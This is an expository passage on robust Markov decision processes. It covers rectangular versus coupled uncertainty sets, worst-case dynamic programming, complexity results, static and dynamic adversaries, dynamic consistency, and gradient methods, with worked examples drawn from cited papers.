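The planner computes a worst-case value for each action and takes the largest, so some deterministic policy is optimal. For given values $v$, the adversary can choose the worst row for every action without knowing the agent's action, and sa-rectangularity guarantees that one model in the uncertainty set contains all these rows. Strong duality therefore holds without a minimax theorem, and the set need not be convex.

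For an s-rectangular set, the adversary may have to do less damage to one action to do more to another, and its best choice depends on how often the agent takes each. The planner therefore has to solve a small game in every state, and the solution may be a randomised policy. The policy's probabilities can be irrational even in a tiny problem whose parameters are all rational. In one such example from Grand-Clément, with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, the only optimal stationary policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73. This does little harm in practice, because value iteration only approximates the optimal policy anyway.

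### Finding the worst row

Each application of $T$ requires minimising over rows in every state. For the total-variation ball described earlier, which many papers call an L1 ball, this takes little more than sorting. Let $\bar p$ be the nominal row, $\kappa$ the radius and $z(s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')$ the value of landing in $s'$. Moving probability $m$ from one next state to another uses $2m$ of the radius, because one entry falls by $m$ and another rises by $m$.

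1. Sort the next states by $z$.
2. Set the amount to move at $\kappa/2$, or at all the probability outside the lowest-valued state if that is smaller.
3. Take this amount from the highest-valued state first, and move on to the next highest when it is empty.
4. Add everything taken to the lowest-valued state.

*Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann) gives an example with four next states worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their nominal probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, so the nominal expectation is 2.6. With a radius of 0.6, the adversary can move 0.3 of the probability. It moves 0.2 from the first state and 0.1 from the second to the last, which gives the row $(0,\,0.2,\,0.4,\,0.4)$ and an expectation of 1.8. The adversary empties the most valuable states first, so the damage per unit of probability falls as it moves more. Halving the radius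 to 0.3 therefore reduces the loss only from 0.8 to 0.45.

The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of next states. A general-purpose linear programming solver can handle the same problem, but its worst-case running time grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of states, according to Ho and colleagues.

When the actions in a state share one radius, the set is s-rectangular, and the adversary must also divide the radius between them. Suppose the state in the example has a second action with nominal probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 over the same next states, for an expectation of 2.3. The two actions share a radius of 0.6. By strong duality, the planner can solve this as if the adversary moved first and minimized the better action's expectation. The adversary can bring both actions down to 2.0 by moving 0.2 of the probability in the first action's distribution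 and 0.1 in the second's. This uses the whole radius, so the value is 2.0.

Ho and colleagues find this level by bisection. Their algorithm tries a level, computes the radius each action needs to reach it, and adjusts the level until the radii add up to the budget. Each trial requires only the kind of calculation used for sa-rectangular sets.

The agent can guarantee a value of 2.0 by tossing a fair coin between the two actions. If it always took the first, the adversary would use the whole radius on that action and lower the value to 1.8. Always taking the second would give 1.6.

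### How tractable is tractable?

Value iteration slows down as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so planners often prefer policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy by solving the adversary's decision process, improves the policy with $T$, and repeats. In ordinary Markov decision processes, planners commonly save time by evaluating each policy only approximately. In the robust problem, alternating between an approximate minimum and a maximum can make the algorithm cycle forever. Ho and colleagues note that later work cast doubt on the convergence guarantees of early robust versions, including Satia and Lave's from 1973. Their method reduces the allowed evaluation error each round, faster than by a factor of $\gamma$, and its overall error shrinks at least as fast as the error bound for value iteration. In their experiments, it ran many orders of magnitude faster than value iteration with a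 linear programming solver.

These algorithms compute approximate solutions. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) studies the exact problem of deciding whether any policy guarantees a given return, for uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities. It shows that under sa-rectangularity, the exact worst-case return of a given stationary policy can be computed in polynomial time. A proposed deterministic policy can therefore be checked quickly, which places the decision problem in NP. If the discount factor is a fixed constant, robust policy iteration finds an optimal policy in polynomial time.

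Suilen and Pérez prove that if the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm for planning would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question. For s-rectangular sets, they show only that the decision problem is in PSPACE, meaning it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time. Rectangular planning is thus easy to approximate at a moderate discount factor, but may not be easy to solve exactly for every discount factor.

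### Why other sets fail

A planner might hope that some cleverly designed coupled set would also work with dynamic programming. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that no closed convex set does so in general, and Grand-Clément's notes of November 2026 extend the result from evaluating policies to finding the best one. For a closed uncertainty set, the following statements are equivalent:

1. For all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions, the fixed point of $T$ gives the best worst-case return over the convex hull of the set.
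2. The set has the simultaneous solvability property.
3. The convex hull of the set is s-rectangular.

Here is the exact form of the simultaneous solvability property from the previous section. Assign any number $U(s,a,s')$ to each transition. In each state $s$, some models in the set minimise

$$\sum_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s,a,s').$$

The property holds if, for every $U$, some model minimises this sum in all states at once. Dynamic programming needs such a model because it minimises separately in each state and then treats the results as if they came from the same environment.

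To see why dynamic programming implies the property, set the discount factor to 0, so that only the first reward counts. Let the agent start in each state with equal probability, choose uniformly among its actions and receive the rewards $U$. Its true worst-case return is the lowest average payoff that a single model can produce. Dynamic programming instead finds the lowest payoff in each state and averages those. If the two numbers agree, the model with the lowest average must also have the lowest payoff in every state, since no state's payoff can fall below its own minimum. (For planning, Grand-Clément adjusts the rewards so that the uniform policy is optimal.)

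For the robot that must cross only one randomly chosen channel, the true worst case is 0.7, but dynamic programming gives 0.5.

Next, simultaneous solvability implies that a closed convex set is rectangular. Suppose a closed convex set has this property but is not rectangular. Its s-rectangular extension then contains a model $P'$ outside the set. A closed convex set can be separated from any point outside it, so some linear objective is strictly lower at $P'$ than at every model in the set. This objective is a sum of one term per state, and by simultaneous solvability, one model in the set minimises all the terms together. Its objective value is therefore no higher than that of any model in the extension, including $P'$, which is a contradiction. The last implication, from a rectangular convex hull back to dynamic programming, is the positive result described above.

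The same argument, with state-action pairs in place of states, shows that the simpler operator for sa-rectangular sets is correct in general only if the convex hull is sa-rectangular.

### One policy for every start

Optimality from every start characterises the same sets. Grand-Clément considers closed convex sets in problems with at least two states and two actions. If, for all rewards and discount factors, some policy is optimal from every starting distribution, then the set is s-rectangular, even if the policy may use memory. If the policy can also always be deterministic, then the convex hull of the set is sa-rectangular, and this result does not require the set to be convex.

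In the insurance example from the previous section, the coupled set breaks the property. With a random start, the agent should take the gamble in the second state exactly half the time. An agent certain to start in that state has no insurance and should never take the gamble, so no single policy is optimal for both starts. This conflict depends on the start being random. Grand-Clément shows that even for a coupled set, some history-dependent policy is optimal from every start known with certainty.

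The general proof constructs a conflict of this kind for any closed convex set that isn't s-rectangular. In some state, the adversary has one best block when the start is random and a different one when the agent is sure to start there. Under the chosen rewards, a policy optimal from every start would have to use every action in that state. Such a policy must be a best response to both blocks, so all the actions must be equally good under each one. This forces the payoffs under the two blocks to be proportional, which the construction rules out.

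### Particular problems can escape

All these converse results require dynamic programming, or a single optimal policy, to work for all rewards. A coupled set that fails this requirement may still cause no trouble in a particular task. If every reward is zero, for example, dynamic programming is correct for any set. In the rain example, which is less trivial, the adversary picks $t=1$ at both crossings, so working backwards gives the correct worst case.

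The adversary's choices are less likely to conflict when the reward never depends on the next state, as in the earlier example of two states that share one transition row. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that for all such rewards, and any discount factor and start, dynamic programming works with some coupled sets, including those called r-rectangular.

The fixed point is always the worst case over the rectangular extension, so whenever it is correct for a coupled set, the coupling does not change the guarantee. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that coupled sets of this kind may describe the uncertainty more realistically but do not change the assessment of any policy. A planner who adopts a coupled set because the rectangular one is too cautious therefore needs another method, such as an approximation or an algorithm designed for one particular form of coupling.

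## Is the environment fixed but unknown, or can it change at every step?

In the examples so far, the adversary picks one model before the agent starts and keeps it for the whole run. This suits a machine with a constant but unknown defect, but it suits the river less well if the water can shift between channels while the robot is walking. Suilen, Badings and colleagues trace the distinction to Iyengar, who called the two cases static and dynamic uncertainty, and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who called them time-stationary and time-varying. Iyengar showed that the distinction doesn't affect the best guaranteed return when the set is sa-rectangular. For other sets, it can change both the guaranteed return and the kind of policy that achieves it.

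### Three adversaries that choose again

Grand-Clément lets the adversary pick a new model from the same uncertainty set at every step, using everything that has happened so far. There are three versions, which differ in how much of the current step the adversary sees first:

- The adversary sees the current state and the agent's action, then picks.
- The adversary sees the current state but picks before the agent acts.
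- The adversary picks before seeing the current state, and knows only the earlier states and actions.

An example from Suilen, Badings and colleagues shows how much the adversary gains by seeing the agent's action first. The agent chooses once between two actions. One yields 50 with probability $x$ and 100 otherwise, and the other swaps the two probabilities. The adversary can set $x$ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If it sees the action first, it gives the lower payoff a probability of 0.9, and the agent's expected payoff is 55. If it has to set $x$ first, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent's expected payoff is 75.

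An adversary can do more harm if it sees the state before it acts. Suppose the robot starts at one of the two channels at random and has to cross only that one. An adversary that sees where the robot is sends the water there, and the robot crosses with probability 0.5. If the adversary has to divide the water before seeing the robot, it can't lower that probability below 0.7.

### Why the coupling drops out

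An adversary that sees the current state and can choose again at every step needs to pick only the rows for that state, because the other rows don't affect the current step. Constraints that link different states therefore never restrict it. If it also sees the action, it needs to pick only one row, so constraints that link actions don't restrict it either.

Grand-Clément turns this into two theorems, which hold for any closed uncertainty set. Against an adversary that sees the state and the action, the set is equivalent to its sa-rectangular extension. Against one that sees only the state, it is equivalent to its s-rectangular extension. For a stationary policy $\pi$, equivalence means that

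$$\inf_{\kappa}\,R(\pi,\kappa)\;=\;\min_{P\in\mathrm{Rec}(\mathcal{P})}R(\pi,P),$$

where $\kappa$ ranges over the adversary's strategies and $\mathrm{Rec}(\mathcal{P})$ is the matching extension. The right-hand side contains only fixed models. In both cases some stationary policy is the agent's best choice from every start, even if the agent could use memory.

The argument has two halves.

1. Suppose the agent has committed to a stationary policy. The adversary then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so one of its best strategies is to make the same choice at every visit to a state. Such a strategy is a fixed model in the extension.
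2. Let $v^\star$ be the fixed point of the robust Bellman operator for the extension, and let the agent play the action probabilities that attain the maximum in each state. Whatever the adversary picks, the expected reward plus the discounted $v^\star$ of the next state is at least $v^\star$ of the current state. Chaining this inequality over all steps shows that the agent's return is at least $v^\star$ of the starting state, however often the adversary changes its mind.

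In the river, the adversary can now send the water into the first channel and then, while the robot walks on, into the second. Crossing both succeeds with probability 0.25, so the right robust plan is to stay on the bank for 0.35. The rectangular extension, which was too cautious for a fixed but unknown flow, correctly describes this shifting river. Planning with a rectangular set therefore also protects an agent against an environment that changes at every step, as long as each change stays within the set.

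### When the adversary cannot see the state

If the set is s-rectangular, an adversary that picks at each step does equally well whether it picks before or after seeing the state, since it can choose the worst block for every state in advance. If the set is coupled, an adversary that picks before seeing the state is weaker than one that picks after, because the coupling still restricts its choices within each step. It can still be much stronger than an adversary that picks only once.

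Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and a single action, in which the agent earns 1 whenever the process stays in the same state. One model always leads to the first state, another always leads to the second, and the uncertainty set contains these two models and all their mixtures. An adversary that can change the model at every step can alternate between the two so that the process always switches states, and the return is 0. Any fixed mixture sometimes keeps the process in the same state, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the lowest return under a fixed model is 4.99.

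The adversary's task here resembles a partially observable decision process, in which a planner has to act on probabilities over states because it can't see the state. The agent may also need to vary its behaviour over time. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the adversary doesn't know which of two states the agent is in at the first step, but can work out the state at every later step. With $\gamma=0.5$, the agent's best policy takes one of its actions with probability 5/8 at the first step and 1/2 afterwards, which guarantees 0.3125, compared with 0.3 for the best stationary policy.

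### What a fixed model lets the agent learn

If the model stays fixed, the agent can learn what it is. In the three-state example with only $p=0$ and $p=1$, the agent chooses at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and any rewards arrive one step after each choice. With $\gamma=0.9$, these rewards are worth 0.9, 0.729, 0.59 and so on, for a total of 4.74 if every choice earns a reward. Tossing a coin at every choice guarantees half of that, 2.37. The agent can raise the guarantee to 4.29 by tossing the coin only for the first choice, then keeping that action if it reached the good state G and switching if it did not.

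The coin-flip policy collects half of every reward on average. The policy with memory collects half of the first reward on average (0.45) and all of the later ones (3.84 in total), so starting without knowledge of the environment reduces its total reward by only half of the first reward.

The policy with memory relies on the dynamics being fixed. Against an adversary that sees the state and picks $p$ again at each step, no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. The coin still guarantees that much, but the policy with memory is predictable after its first choice. The adversary can then send it to the bad state B every time, which lowers its guarantee to 0.45.

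Memory can raise the guarantee here because the two-model set, although s-rectangular, is not convex. Memory cannot raise the guarantee for a convex s-rectangular set, but learning may still help if the model stays fixed. Suppose $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and the agent uses the same policy with memory. At every choice after the first, it reaches G with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is at least 1/2 for every $p$. It therefore earns at least as much as the coin-flip policy under every fixed model, and it earns 3.60 if $p=0.9$. Both policies have a worst case of 2.37, at $p=0.5$, so the max-min criterion ranks them equally. If $p$ can change within the interval, the policy with memory guarantees only 1.29, while the coin-flip policy still guarantees 2.37.

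### Learning with a convex coupled set

Convexity makes memory useless only if the uncertainty set is also s-rectangular. Grand-Clément shows this with an example that has two states, X and Y. From either state, whatever the agent does, the next state is X with the same unknown probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Every row of the transition model is therefore the same, which is why Grand-Clément calls the set "rank one". The set is convex but not s-rectangular, because X and Y share $p$.

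The agent starts in X, and its two actions are to bet that it will stay in its current state or that it will move. A correct bet earns a reward of 0 for staying and 1 for moving, and a wrong bet earns $-1$ in either case. The best stationary policy bets on staying with probability 2/3 in both states. Its expected reward is $-1/3$ per step whatever $p$ is, so with $\gamma=0.9$ it guarantees an expected discounted return of about $-3.33$.

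A policy that learns uses the same probabilities for the first two steps, then looks at where the first step led. If it led to X, the policy bets from then on that the next state will be X, by betting on staying when in X and on moving when in Y. If the first step led to Y, it always bets on Y. Its expected reward per step is then $-p(1-p)$, which is $-1/4$ at worst. The total guarantee is

$$-\frac13-\frac{\gamma}{3}-\frac{\gamma^2}{4(1-\gamma)}\approx-2.66.$$

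The gain comes from the coupling, which matters here because the reward depends on the next state. The adversary's best choice is $p=2/3$ in X and $p=1/3$ in Y, since each makes both bets in that state lose 1/3 on average. No single model in the set combines these two values, but the s-rectangular extension contains one that does, and an adversary that chooses again after seeing the state can also use both. In either case, no policy can guarantee a return above $-3.33$. Against the changing adversary, the policy that learns can lose every bet from the third step on, for a return of $-8.73$.

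### Plans that still look good tomorrow

The word "rectangularity" comes from economics. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) took it from earlier work by Chen and Epstein. The 2002 paper studies an agent that holds a set of probability distributions, called priors, and ranks plans by their lowest expected utility over the set. Such an agent may not follow through on its own plans.

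Suppose the river's flow is fixed, and the robot can stop after the first channel for a guaranteed payoff of 0.6. At the start, its best plan is to cross both channels, which guarantees 0.45. A plan to stop halfway guarantees only $0.5\times0.6=0.30$. But once the robot has crossed the first channel, every value of $t$ is still possible, and the worst case for the second crossing alone is 0.5. If the robot replans there, it stops and takes the 0.6. A robot that foresees this should value the trip at 0.30 and stay on the bank for a payoff of 0.35.

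Dynamic consistency rules out such reversals. If two plans are identical today and one will be at least as good tomorrow whatever the agent learns, a dynamically consistent agent ranks that plan at least as high today. Epstein and Schneider (2003) prove that an agent with multiple priors is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule.

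Rectangular here means that the set contains every combination of a belief about the next step with beliefs about what follows, even if these come from different priors. This is the mixing test applied to histories instead of states. For any given policy, an adversary that sees the state and chooses again at every step generates a set of this kind. A fixed model generally does not, because the same row must apply at every visit to a state. Epstein and Schneider (2003) draw a parallel distinction in *IID* between repeated experiments that are identical and ones that are only indistinguishable, meaning that the agent has the same information about each but they may differ.

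### Adding models that nobody believes

Epstein and Schneider illustrate the drawback with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green. Someone draws one ball. Bet A pays 1 if it is red or green, and bet B pays 1 if it is blue or green. The agent believes that the probability of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Bet B is worth exactly 2/3 today, while A is worth 1/2 in the worst case, so the agent prefers B.

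Tomorrow the agent will learn whether the ball is green. If it is, both bets pay. If it isn't, the worst-case probability is 0.4 for red and 1/3 for blue, so the agent prefers A. So either way, the agent will find A at least as good as B tomorrow, which contradicts its preference for B today.

Enlarging the set until it is rectangular removes the contradiction by lowering the worst case of B to 4/9. But the enlarged set must include a prior under which the ball is red with probability 5/9, although the agent knows exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic here but find it natural where beliefs concern one step at a time, as with a random walk whose chance of going up lies in a given interval at each step.

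Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would be rectangular and the enlarged one would not. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) warns that the term "rectangular" can mislead for this reason.

Hansen and Sargent (2020), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, object that the enlargement adds models whether or not the agent finds them plausible. They follow the statistician I. J. Good, who held that a worst-case plan is reasonable only if the worst-case prior behind it is reasonable. They add that the resulting plan can be inadmissible, meaning that another plan does at least as well under every model the agent believes possible and better under at least one. With a fixed flow, staying on the bank is inadmissible because crossing both channels has a higher expected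 payoff for every $t$. The trouble is greatest when the agent allows for any model within a given relative entropy of the ones it trusts, because the rectangular version of that set can be so large that the decision problem becomes degenerate. Hansen and Sargent instead penalise the adversary in proportion to how far it departs from the trusted models.

Epstein and Schneider anticipated this objection in their original paper. They distinguish the models an agent considers possible from the priors that represent its choices, and only the second set has to be rectangular. Enlarging the first set to make it rectangular leaves every belief about the next step unchanged and adds only what backward induction requires. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) gives axioms for this approach, in which the agent starts with one set of priors and bases its choices on the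 set's rectangular extension.

The reply shows that the agent's beliefs are not absurd, but the robot still stays on the bank. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the robot can commit to a policy. Epstein and Schneider wrote for settings where full commitment is impossible. If the robot will inevitably replan at the second channel and stop there, it cannot obtain the guarantee of 0.45. A robot that carries out a policy computed before departure does get the 0.45, as long as the flow is fixed. For such a robot, dynamic consistency is a weak reason to give up a coupled set. A much better reason is that the dynamics may change during the run.

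## How hard is planning against a fully coupled set?

A coupled set gives a higher guarantee than its rectangular extension and can make better use of limited data, but the methods that replace dynamic programming are slow or approximate. Although several papers claimed that gradient descent would find the best policy, a 2026 counterexample shows that it can fail with only two models.

### Why one joint region uses data better

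*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) argues for one confidence region for the whole transition table instead of a separate region for each row. The argument is based on the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be. Let $\xi$ list the unknown transition probabilities, $\hat\xi$ be the values that make the observed history most likely, and $n$ be the length of that history.

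1. Near its peak, the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic. Moving from $\hat\xi$ to $\xi$ lowers it by about $\tfrac12(\xi-\hat\xi)^\top H(\xi-\hat\xi)$, where the matrix $H$ measures how sharply the data separate nearby models.
2. As $n$ grows, $H/n$ approaches a fixed matrix $I$, the Fisher information, and the estimation error becomes normal with covariance $I^{-1}/n$.
3. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator has a smaller covariance when $n$ is large.
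4. This suggests that the smallest region with a given confidence is the ellipsoid of all $\xi$ for which $(\xi-\hat\xi)^\top H(\xi-\hat\xi)$ stays below some constant.

The ellipsoid limits only the total error across all rows, so it is coupled, like the likelihood-based region it approximates.

The argument holds only for large samples, and "smallest" refers to volume, which is not quite what matters to a planner. The joint region helps policies whose return depends on many estimates. Suppose there are 20 unknown probabilities with independent, normal errors of equal size. Separate intervals with a joint confidence of 95% must extend 3.0 standard errors each way, while the joint region is a ball with a radius of 5.6 standard errors. If all 20 errors affect the return equally, the worst total error is 60 standard errors with the intervals and 25 with the ball. But if the return depends on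 only one of the probabilities, the intervals give the smaller worst error, 3.0 standard errors against 5.6.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare a ball with its rectangular extension. The ball's share of the extension's volume shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, and most of the extra volume lies near corners where every estimate is badly wrong. Li and colleagues report more direct evidence from a machine-replacement problem that Wiesemann and colleagues used as a test. Replacing the joint region with its s-rectangular extension raised the cost under the true model by up to 30%, and the sa-rectangular extension raised it by up to 60%.

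### Evaluating a single policy is NP-hard

Evaluating a fixed policy over a coupled set can be NP-hard. A short proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network of one-way streets has a route that visits each of its $n$ junctions exactly once and returns to the start. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

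The network becomes an evaluation problem if the junctions are the states and the agent has only one action, and therefore only one policy. The agent starts at junction 1 and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there. At each junction, the adversary chooses the probabilities of following each street or staying put. The one coupling constraint is that, for every junction, the probabilities of entering it from all the junctions, including itself, must add up to 1. These constraints are linear, so the uncertainty set is convex.

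1. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps the agent takes to get back to junction 1. The return is $1/(1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau])$, so the adversary wants $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$ to be as small as possible.
2. Because of the constraint, the agent spends equal time in the long run at each junction it can reach. If it can reach $m$ junctions, the average of $\tau$ is therefore $m$, which is at most $n$.
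3. The function $\gamma^\tau$ is convex in $\tau$, so $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]\ge\gamma^m\ge\gamma^n$. Equality requires that the agent can reach all $n$ junctions and always returns after exactly $n$ steps.
4. An agent that always takes exactly $n$ steps can't pass the same junction twice on the way, because skipping the loop in between would give a possible shorter trip. It therefore visits every junction once, which is a Hamiltonian cycle.

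Conversely, if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can send the agent around it. The worst-case return therefore equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ if such a cycle exists and is higher otherwise. With four junctions and $\gamma=0.9$, this threshold is 2.91. Without the constraint on entries, the set would be rectangular, and dynamic programming would find the worst table easily.

Wiesemann and colleagues proved the stronger result that evaluating a policy is strongly NP-hard for coupled sets described by linear inequalities. Li and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can evaluate every such policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of digits of accuracy. At best, the running time could be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error.

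### The best policy depends on the start

With a coupled set, there may be no single policy that is best from every start, as the insurance example showed. Suppose the robot at the river needs to cross only the channel where it starts, and succeeds with probability $0.9-0.4t$ at the first channel and $0.5+0.4t$ at the second, as before. It can also take a sure payoff of 0.6 instead of crossing. If it is equally likely to start at either channel, it should always cross, which guarantees 0.7. If it starts at the first channel 90% of the time, the best policy crosses there with probability 1/9 and always crosses at the second, which guarantees 0.62.

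This problem does not arise when the model is known, because, as Grand-Clément notes, a policy that is optimal for a start distribution covering every state is then optimal from every start. With the coupled set in the river example, the 50–50 and 90–10 distributions require different policies even though both cover both channels. Algorithms for coupled sets therefore fix the starting distribution and optimise one number, and a planner who changes the distribution has to solve the problem again.

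### Searching for the worst model

Gradient methods for this problem have two loops. The inner loop searches for the worst model for the current policy, and the outer loop improves the policy against that model. Li and colleagues offer two methods for the inner loop. They work with costs instead of rewards, so the adversary tries to maximize the expected cost $V(\xi)$.

Both methods use the slope of $V$ with respect to each transition probability. For the transition from $(s,a)$ to $s'$, the slope is the discounted frequency with which the agent visits $(s,a)$, multiplied by the expected cost when that step leads to $s'$. Following the slope uphill can end at a local maximum, so the first method, projected Langevin dynamics, adds random noise:

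$$\xi_{m+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\Big(\xi_m+\eta\,\nabla V(\xi_m)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;w_m\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $w_m$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and Proj moves the result to the nearest point in the uncertainty set. In the long run, the method visits models with a frequency roughly proportional to $e^{\beta V(\xi)}$, so if $\beta$ is large, it spends most of its time near the global maximum. Li and colleagues prove that its expected error falls below any $\varepsilon$, but the number of steps in their bound grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters.

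Their second method is a Frank–Wolfe algorithm. In each round, it linearises $V$ at the current model, finds the model in the set that maximises the linear approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. It stops after at most $8\gamma^2/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5)$ rounds, when no model in the set would increase the linear approximation by much, but the model it has reached may not be the true worst case.

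In the river example, when the robot has to cross both channels, its chance of success is $0.45+0.16\,t(1-t)$. An adversary that starts its search at $t=0.5$ stops there because the slope is zero. The success probability at that point is 0.49, but the worst case is 0.45.

The error bound depends on what Li and colleagues call the degree of non-rectangularity. At a given model, this is the best linearised gain available to an adversary with the s-rectangular extension, minus the best gain available with the coupled set. At $t=0.5$, both crossings succeed with probability 0.7. The rectangular adversary can lower both by 0.2, for a linearised gain of $0.7\times0.2+0.7\times0.2=0.28$. The coupled adversary gains nothing, because lowering one probability raises the other by the same amount. The degree at this model is therefore 0.28. Writing $\delta$ for the largest degree at any model in the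 set, the bound is

$$\text{error}\ \le\ D\,(2\varepsilon+\delta),$$

where $D\ge1$ is the largest ratio between the frequencies with which the policy visits a state under two models in the extension. The theorem assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so the river only illustrates the definition. It does suggest that the bound can be loose, since the actual error is 0.04. If the set is s-rectangular, $\delta=0$ and the method finds the true worst case to any accuracy.

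In a test on a 5-by-5 grid, the Langevin method found models that were worse for the policy than those the Frank–Wolfe method found when the coupled set was small. The difference reached 80% on 2-by-2 grids. The Langevin method was also faster, taking 310 to 430 seconds compared with 500 to 1,950. But it ran for only 100 steps, so the theorem does not guarantee that it found the worst model, and an incomplete search makes a policy look safer than it is. Planning with the rectangular extension can be too pessimistic, but it never overstates a policy's safety.

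For the machine-replacement problem, Li and colleagues combined the Langevin search with gradient steps on the policy. The best achievable cost with perfect knowledge is 5.98. With 25 unknown parameters, 500 observations and an 80% confidence region, their policy had a cost of 8.34 under the true model, compared with 15.72 for an earlier approximation by Wiesemann and colleagues. With 5,000 observations, the costs fell to 6.23 and 6.64.

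### Splitting a shared error budget

The Hamiltonian cycle proof needs a separate linear constraint for every junction. Kumar and colleagues point out that the proof by Wiesemann and colleagues, which they describe as a reduction from integer programming, also depends on many constraints. A set with a single limit on the total error might therefore be easier to plan against. They study sets in which the whole table lies within a distance $\beta$ of the nominal table $\hat P$ in $L_p$ norm. For $p=2$, this is the straight-line distance.

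An adversary with such a set can be thought of as first dividing its error budget among the state-action pairs. Once it has fixed a division $b$, it faces an sa-rectangular set, in which the worst table is known to have the form $\hat P-bk^\top$. The vector $k$ gives one direction in which to shift probability, and the adversary uses it in every row. It only has to choose $b$ and $k$, and the worst-case return of a policy $\pi$ is

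$$R(\pi,\hat P)-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{\langle k,v\rangle\,\langle d,b\rangle}{1+\gamma\langle k,v_b\rangle}.$$

Here $v$ lists the state values under the nominal model, $d$ is the policy's occupancy measure, and $v_b$ lists the values the states would have if the errors in $b$ were rewards. Angle brackets denote a sum of products. The adversary gains by using its budget on pairs the agent visits often, which raises $\langle d,b\rangle$, and by moving probability away from valuable states, which raises $\langle k,v\rangle$.

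Kumar and colleagues find the maximum by binary search, which halves the remaining error at each step. But each step requires maximising the length of $Ax$, where $A$ is a matrix and $x$ is a vector of limited length with no negative entries. This problem is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices, and they solve it approximately with eigenvectors when $p=2$. The binary search therefore does not prove that evaluation is easy for these sets. In their experiments, binary search did far better than random sampling. A general-purpose optimiser did slightly better still on average but sometimes got stuck at poor solutions.

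The formula also requires $\beta$ to be small enough that no table in the ball contains a negative probability. This excludes any nominal model with impossible transitions, such as a grid where the agent can move only to neighbouring cells.

### Gradient descent can stop at a bad policy

A planner who can always find the worst model still has to improve the policy. In an ordinary Markov decision process, gradient descent on the policy works because of a property called gradient dominance. If a policy is far from optimal, some small change lowers the cost at a substantial rate, so descent can't get stuck at a bad policy.

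In the robust problem, several models may tie for worst, each with its own slope. Any weighted average of these slopes is a subgradient, and the corresponding property is called subgradient dominance. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, claimed that it holds for essentially any uncertainty set. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show that it can fail even when the set contains only two models.

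Their example has two ordinary states and a costly state, which the agent pays 1 to leave. The agent starts in each ordinary state with probability 0.45 and in the costly state with probability 0.1, and $\gamma=0.9$. Under the first model, state 1 is dangerous and state 2 is safe:

- Action 1 takes the agent to state 1 from either ordinary state.
- Action 2 takes it from state 1 to the costly state, but keeps it in state 2 if it is already there.

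The second model swaps the roles of states 1 and 2. An agent that always takes action 1 never moves into the costly state, so its expected cost is the 0.1 from starting there. An agent that always takes action 2 moves into the costly state once if it starts in the dangerous state, so its expected cost is $0.1+0.45\times0.9=0.505$ under either model.

Suppose this second agent starts taking action 1 in state 1 with a small probability $x$. Under the first model, this delays the costly visit and lowers the cost by about $0.04x$. Under the second model, it takes the agent out of a safe state and raises the cost by about $7.3x$, so the adversary picks the second model. Changing the policy in state 2 has the same effect with the models swapped, and changing it slightly in both states also raises the cost. Taking each action half the time costs 1.94, so the agent would have to pass through much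 worse policies to reach the good one. Kitamura and colleagues prove that descent from the bad policy with a small enough step size $\eta$ never moves any action probability more than $3\eta$ from its starting value.

A better algorithm cannot solve the problem in general. Ou and Bi proved that finding an exactly optimal policy for a finite set of models is NP-hard. Kitamura and colleagues extended this result to near-optimal policies, even though a planner can evaluate any policy quickly by checking each model in turn. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause holds. A clause might be "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true".

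The uncertainty set has one model per clause. Under a clause's model, the agent reaches that clause's state and picks one of the clause's three variables. It then moves to the variable's state and picks "true" or "false". The cost is 0 if this choice satisfies the clause and 1 per step forever if it does not. A stationary policy must act the same way in a variable's state whichever clause led there, so it can guarantee a cost of 0 only if a single assignment satisfies every clause. If none does, every stationary policy has a worst-case cost of at least $0.5\,\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$, or 3.6 when $\gamma=0.9$. An algorithm that reliably gets within 3.6 of the optimum would therefore solve 3-SAT.

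A policy with memory could remember the clause and always pay nothing, so this proof shows only that planning with stationary policies is hard.

### Which guarantees survive

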